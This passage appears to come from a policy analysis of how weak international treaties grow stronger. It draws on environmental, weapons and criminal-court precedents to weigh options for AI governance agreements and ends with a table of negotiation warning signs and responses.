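Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, is more sceptical. Some scholars, whom Downs calls transformationalists, believed a treaty should begin with weak demands and no penalties, because states would learn from one another inside it and gradually accept more. Downs presents data from 21 environmental agreements that cast doubt on how reliably this happens. Changes in relative prices seemed to matter more than discussion. In another set of agreements, deeper commitments were correlated with stronger enforcement (0.74). This does not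 show which causes the other, but it fits the tariff model described earlier.

Downs also explains why early success can mislead. Young organisations often begin with coordination problems, in which no state gains by breaking the rule once the others follow it. A procedure for notifying neighbours of a nuclear accident is one example. The US-China channel for AI incidents could also be partly a coordination problem. If it works well, that will show that the two governments can exchange messages, but not whether either would keep a promise to stop training a model that could give it an advantage.

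Prices help explain the difference between the ozone and climate agreements. Chemical companies were developing substitutes for the substances that damage the ozone layer, so giving up those substances became easier soon after governments signed the first ozone agreement. Coal and oil had no comparably cheap substitute in the 1990s.

The air pollution convention grew differently. Its members began by measuring pollution together, which made it harder for a government to deny that its emissions were harming its neighbours. Willing states could then adopt protocols without the rest. The United Kingdom and the United States stayed out of the first sulphur protocol, in 1985, but the United Kingdom joined a stricter one in the 1990s. Byrne, in *1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, finds that the system has, on the whole, helped states agree and reduce pollution. WRI's *The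 Most Successful Air Pollution Treaty You’ve Never Heard Of* credits it with preventing 600,000 premature deaths a year in Europe, although EU law and cleaner fuels must have prevented some of those deaths.

The biological weapons ban is the most worrying precedent for AI, because it covers a technology with both civilian and military uses. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining. Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001. Wasil and colleagues cite US concern about companies' confidential information, an objection AI companies could also raise. Nuclear inspections became stronger only after inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them. Six years later, the International Atomic Energy Agency approved a model agreement for wider inspections.

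Weak agreements have been more likely to grow stronger where compliance became cheaper, members collected facts together, and willing states could move ahead without the others. A disaster or scandal has sometimes strengthened them too, but negotiators can't plan on one.

Rules on governments' own use of AI meet these conditions fairly well. The Council of Europe has published HUDERIA, a voluntary method that any country can use to assess an AI system's effects on human rights. Hoxtell reports that 30 countries took part in a training course on it in June 2025. Assessments should become cheaper as officials gain experience. A later protocol could make them more precise and would avoid the veto over changes to the treaty's own text.

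Limits on frontier training do not meet the first condition. As models become more useful, a government gives up more by restraining its developers, so a strict limit may be harder to agree on in five years than it is now. Governments' fear could also grow enough to outweigh this, but a weak agreement would not cause that fear. A promise to strengthen a frontier training agreement later therefore deserves little weight unless the first text sets a date and a voting rule for doing so.

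### Does a weak text use up political will?

Some critics argue that a weak agreement makes a strong one less likely. Cihon and colleagues warn that an ineffective institution can become "a blockade against better efforts", and that the public failure of a major AI body could discredit later proposals. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* summarises a similar complaint by the researchers Kim and Bridgewater, who see "activity without progress" in many environmental treaties. Some of these treaties appear increasingly important while achieving little, which makes the need for reform easier to overlook.

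More than thirty years of non-binding texts on forests have not led to a treaty, which fits this argument. But there may have been no political will for these texts to use up, because governments had already failed to agree on a forest treaty before they created the forum. Nobody can observe what they would have done without it.

The Copenhagen Accord, which Dimitrov names as another empty agreement, is evidence against the critics. Within a year, more than 80 countries, including all the major economies, had made pledges under it, and the Paris Agreement later used a similar system. Bodansky and Diringer also point to the opposite danger, that repeated failure to get binding commitments can make the whole process look irrelevant.

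A weak text is most likely to prevent a stronger one when it gives sole responsibility for a subject to a body that works by consensus, though the evidence does not show that weak texts generally prevent stronger ones. A state that opposes stronger rules can then tell everyone else to wait until the body finishes its work. Negotiators can reduce the risk by adding a sentence confirming that the agreement does not prevent its members from adopting stricter rules elsewhere.

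### Concessions that expire

Most concessions remain in a treaty whether or not the state that asked for them joins. The United States' right to take part provisionally in the seabed agreement ended in 1998, but the rewritten mining rules and the promise of a council seat stayed.

An AI treaty could contain two versions of a disputed rule. The weaker one would apply at first, and the stronger one would replace it on a fixed date unless the state that wanted the concession had ratified by then. Every party would accept both versions when it joined, so the change would need no new vote.

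The Rome Statute is a precedent for a concession with a time limit, though the limit did not depend on who joined. It allowed a new member to reject the International Criminal Court's authority over war crimes for seven years. France, which had wanted this protection, used it when it joined in 2000 and gave it up in 2008, before the period ended.

An expiry date also reduces the risk of weakening a text to win a state's ratification. In the earlier worked example, weakening the text was worthwhile only if the blocking state was about 94 per cent likely to ratify. If the parties judge the result over ten years, and the strong text replaces the weak one after three years if the state has not ratified, the required probability falls to about 81 per cent.

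A clause that ends a concession if the blocking state has not ratified by a deadline protects the other parties more than it puts pressure on that state, which may not care about the rules of a treaty it has not joined. It could also drive away other members that like the concession. If the seabed rules had returned to their 1982 form because the US Senate did not vote, Germany and Japan might have left. Negotiators should therefore use an expiry date only for a concession that the other members would rather not have made. The deadline should allow at least one full term of the legislature that has to approve the treaty, since a shorter one would give the blocking state an easy excuse for not ratifying.

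| Warning sign during the talks | Likely failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A legislature has published a condition that the draft does not meet | The state signs but does not ratify | Meet the condition or withdraw the concession |
| The state can enjoy most of the benefits from outside | It takes the concession and stays out | Make the concession expire if it has not ratified by a fixed date |
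| The main opposition party rejects the text | The next government leaves | Divide each side's duties into instalments and require long notice |
| No delegation can name a law, budget or practice it would change | The text requires nothing | Add one duty with a date, or settle for a declaration |
| Delegations explain the same word differently | The agreed words hide a disagreement | Apply the draft to concrete cases and narrow it to those on which they agree |
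| Delegations cite another state's exemption | Demands multiply | Publish one test for exemptions and settle them all on the same day |
| Technical limits have no quick procedure for revision | The text is out of date when it takes effect | Move the limits to an annex that a majority can change, or give them an end date |
| Officials cite the existing talks as a reason to refuse others | The weak text blocks a stronger one | State that members may adopt stricter rules elsewhere |
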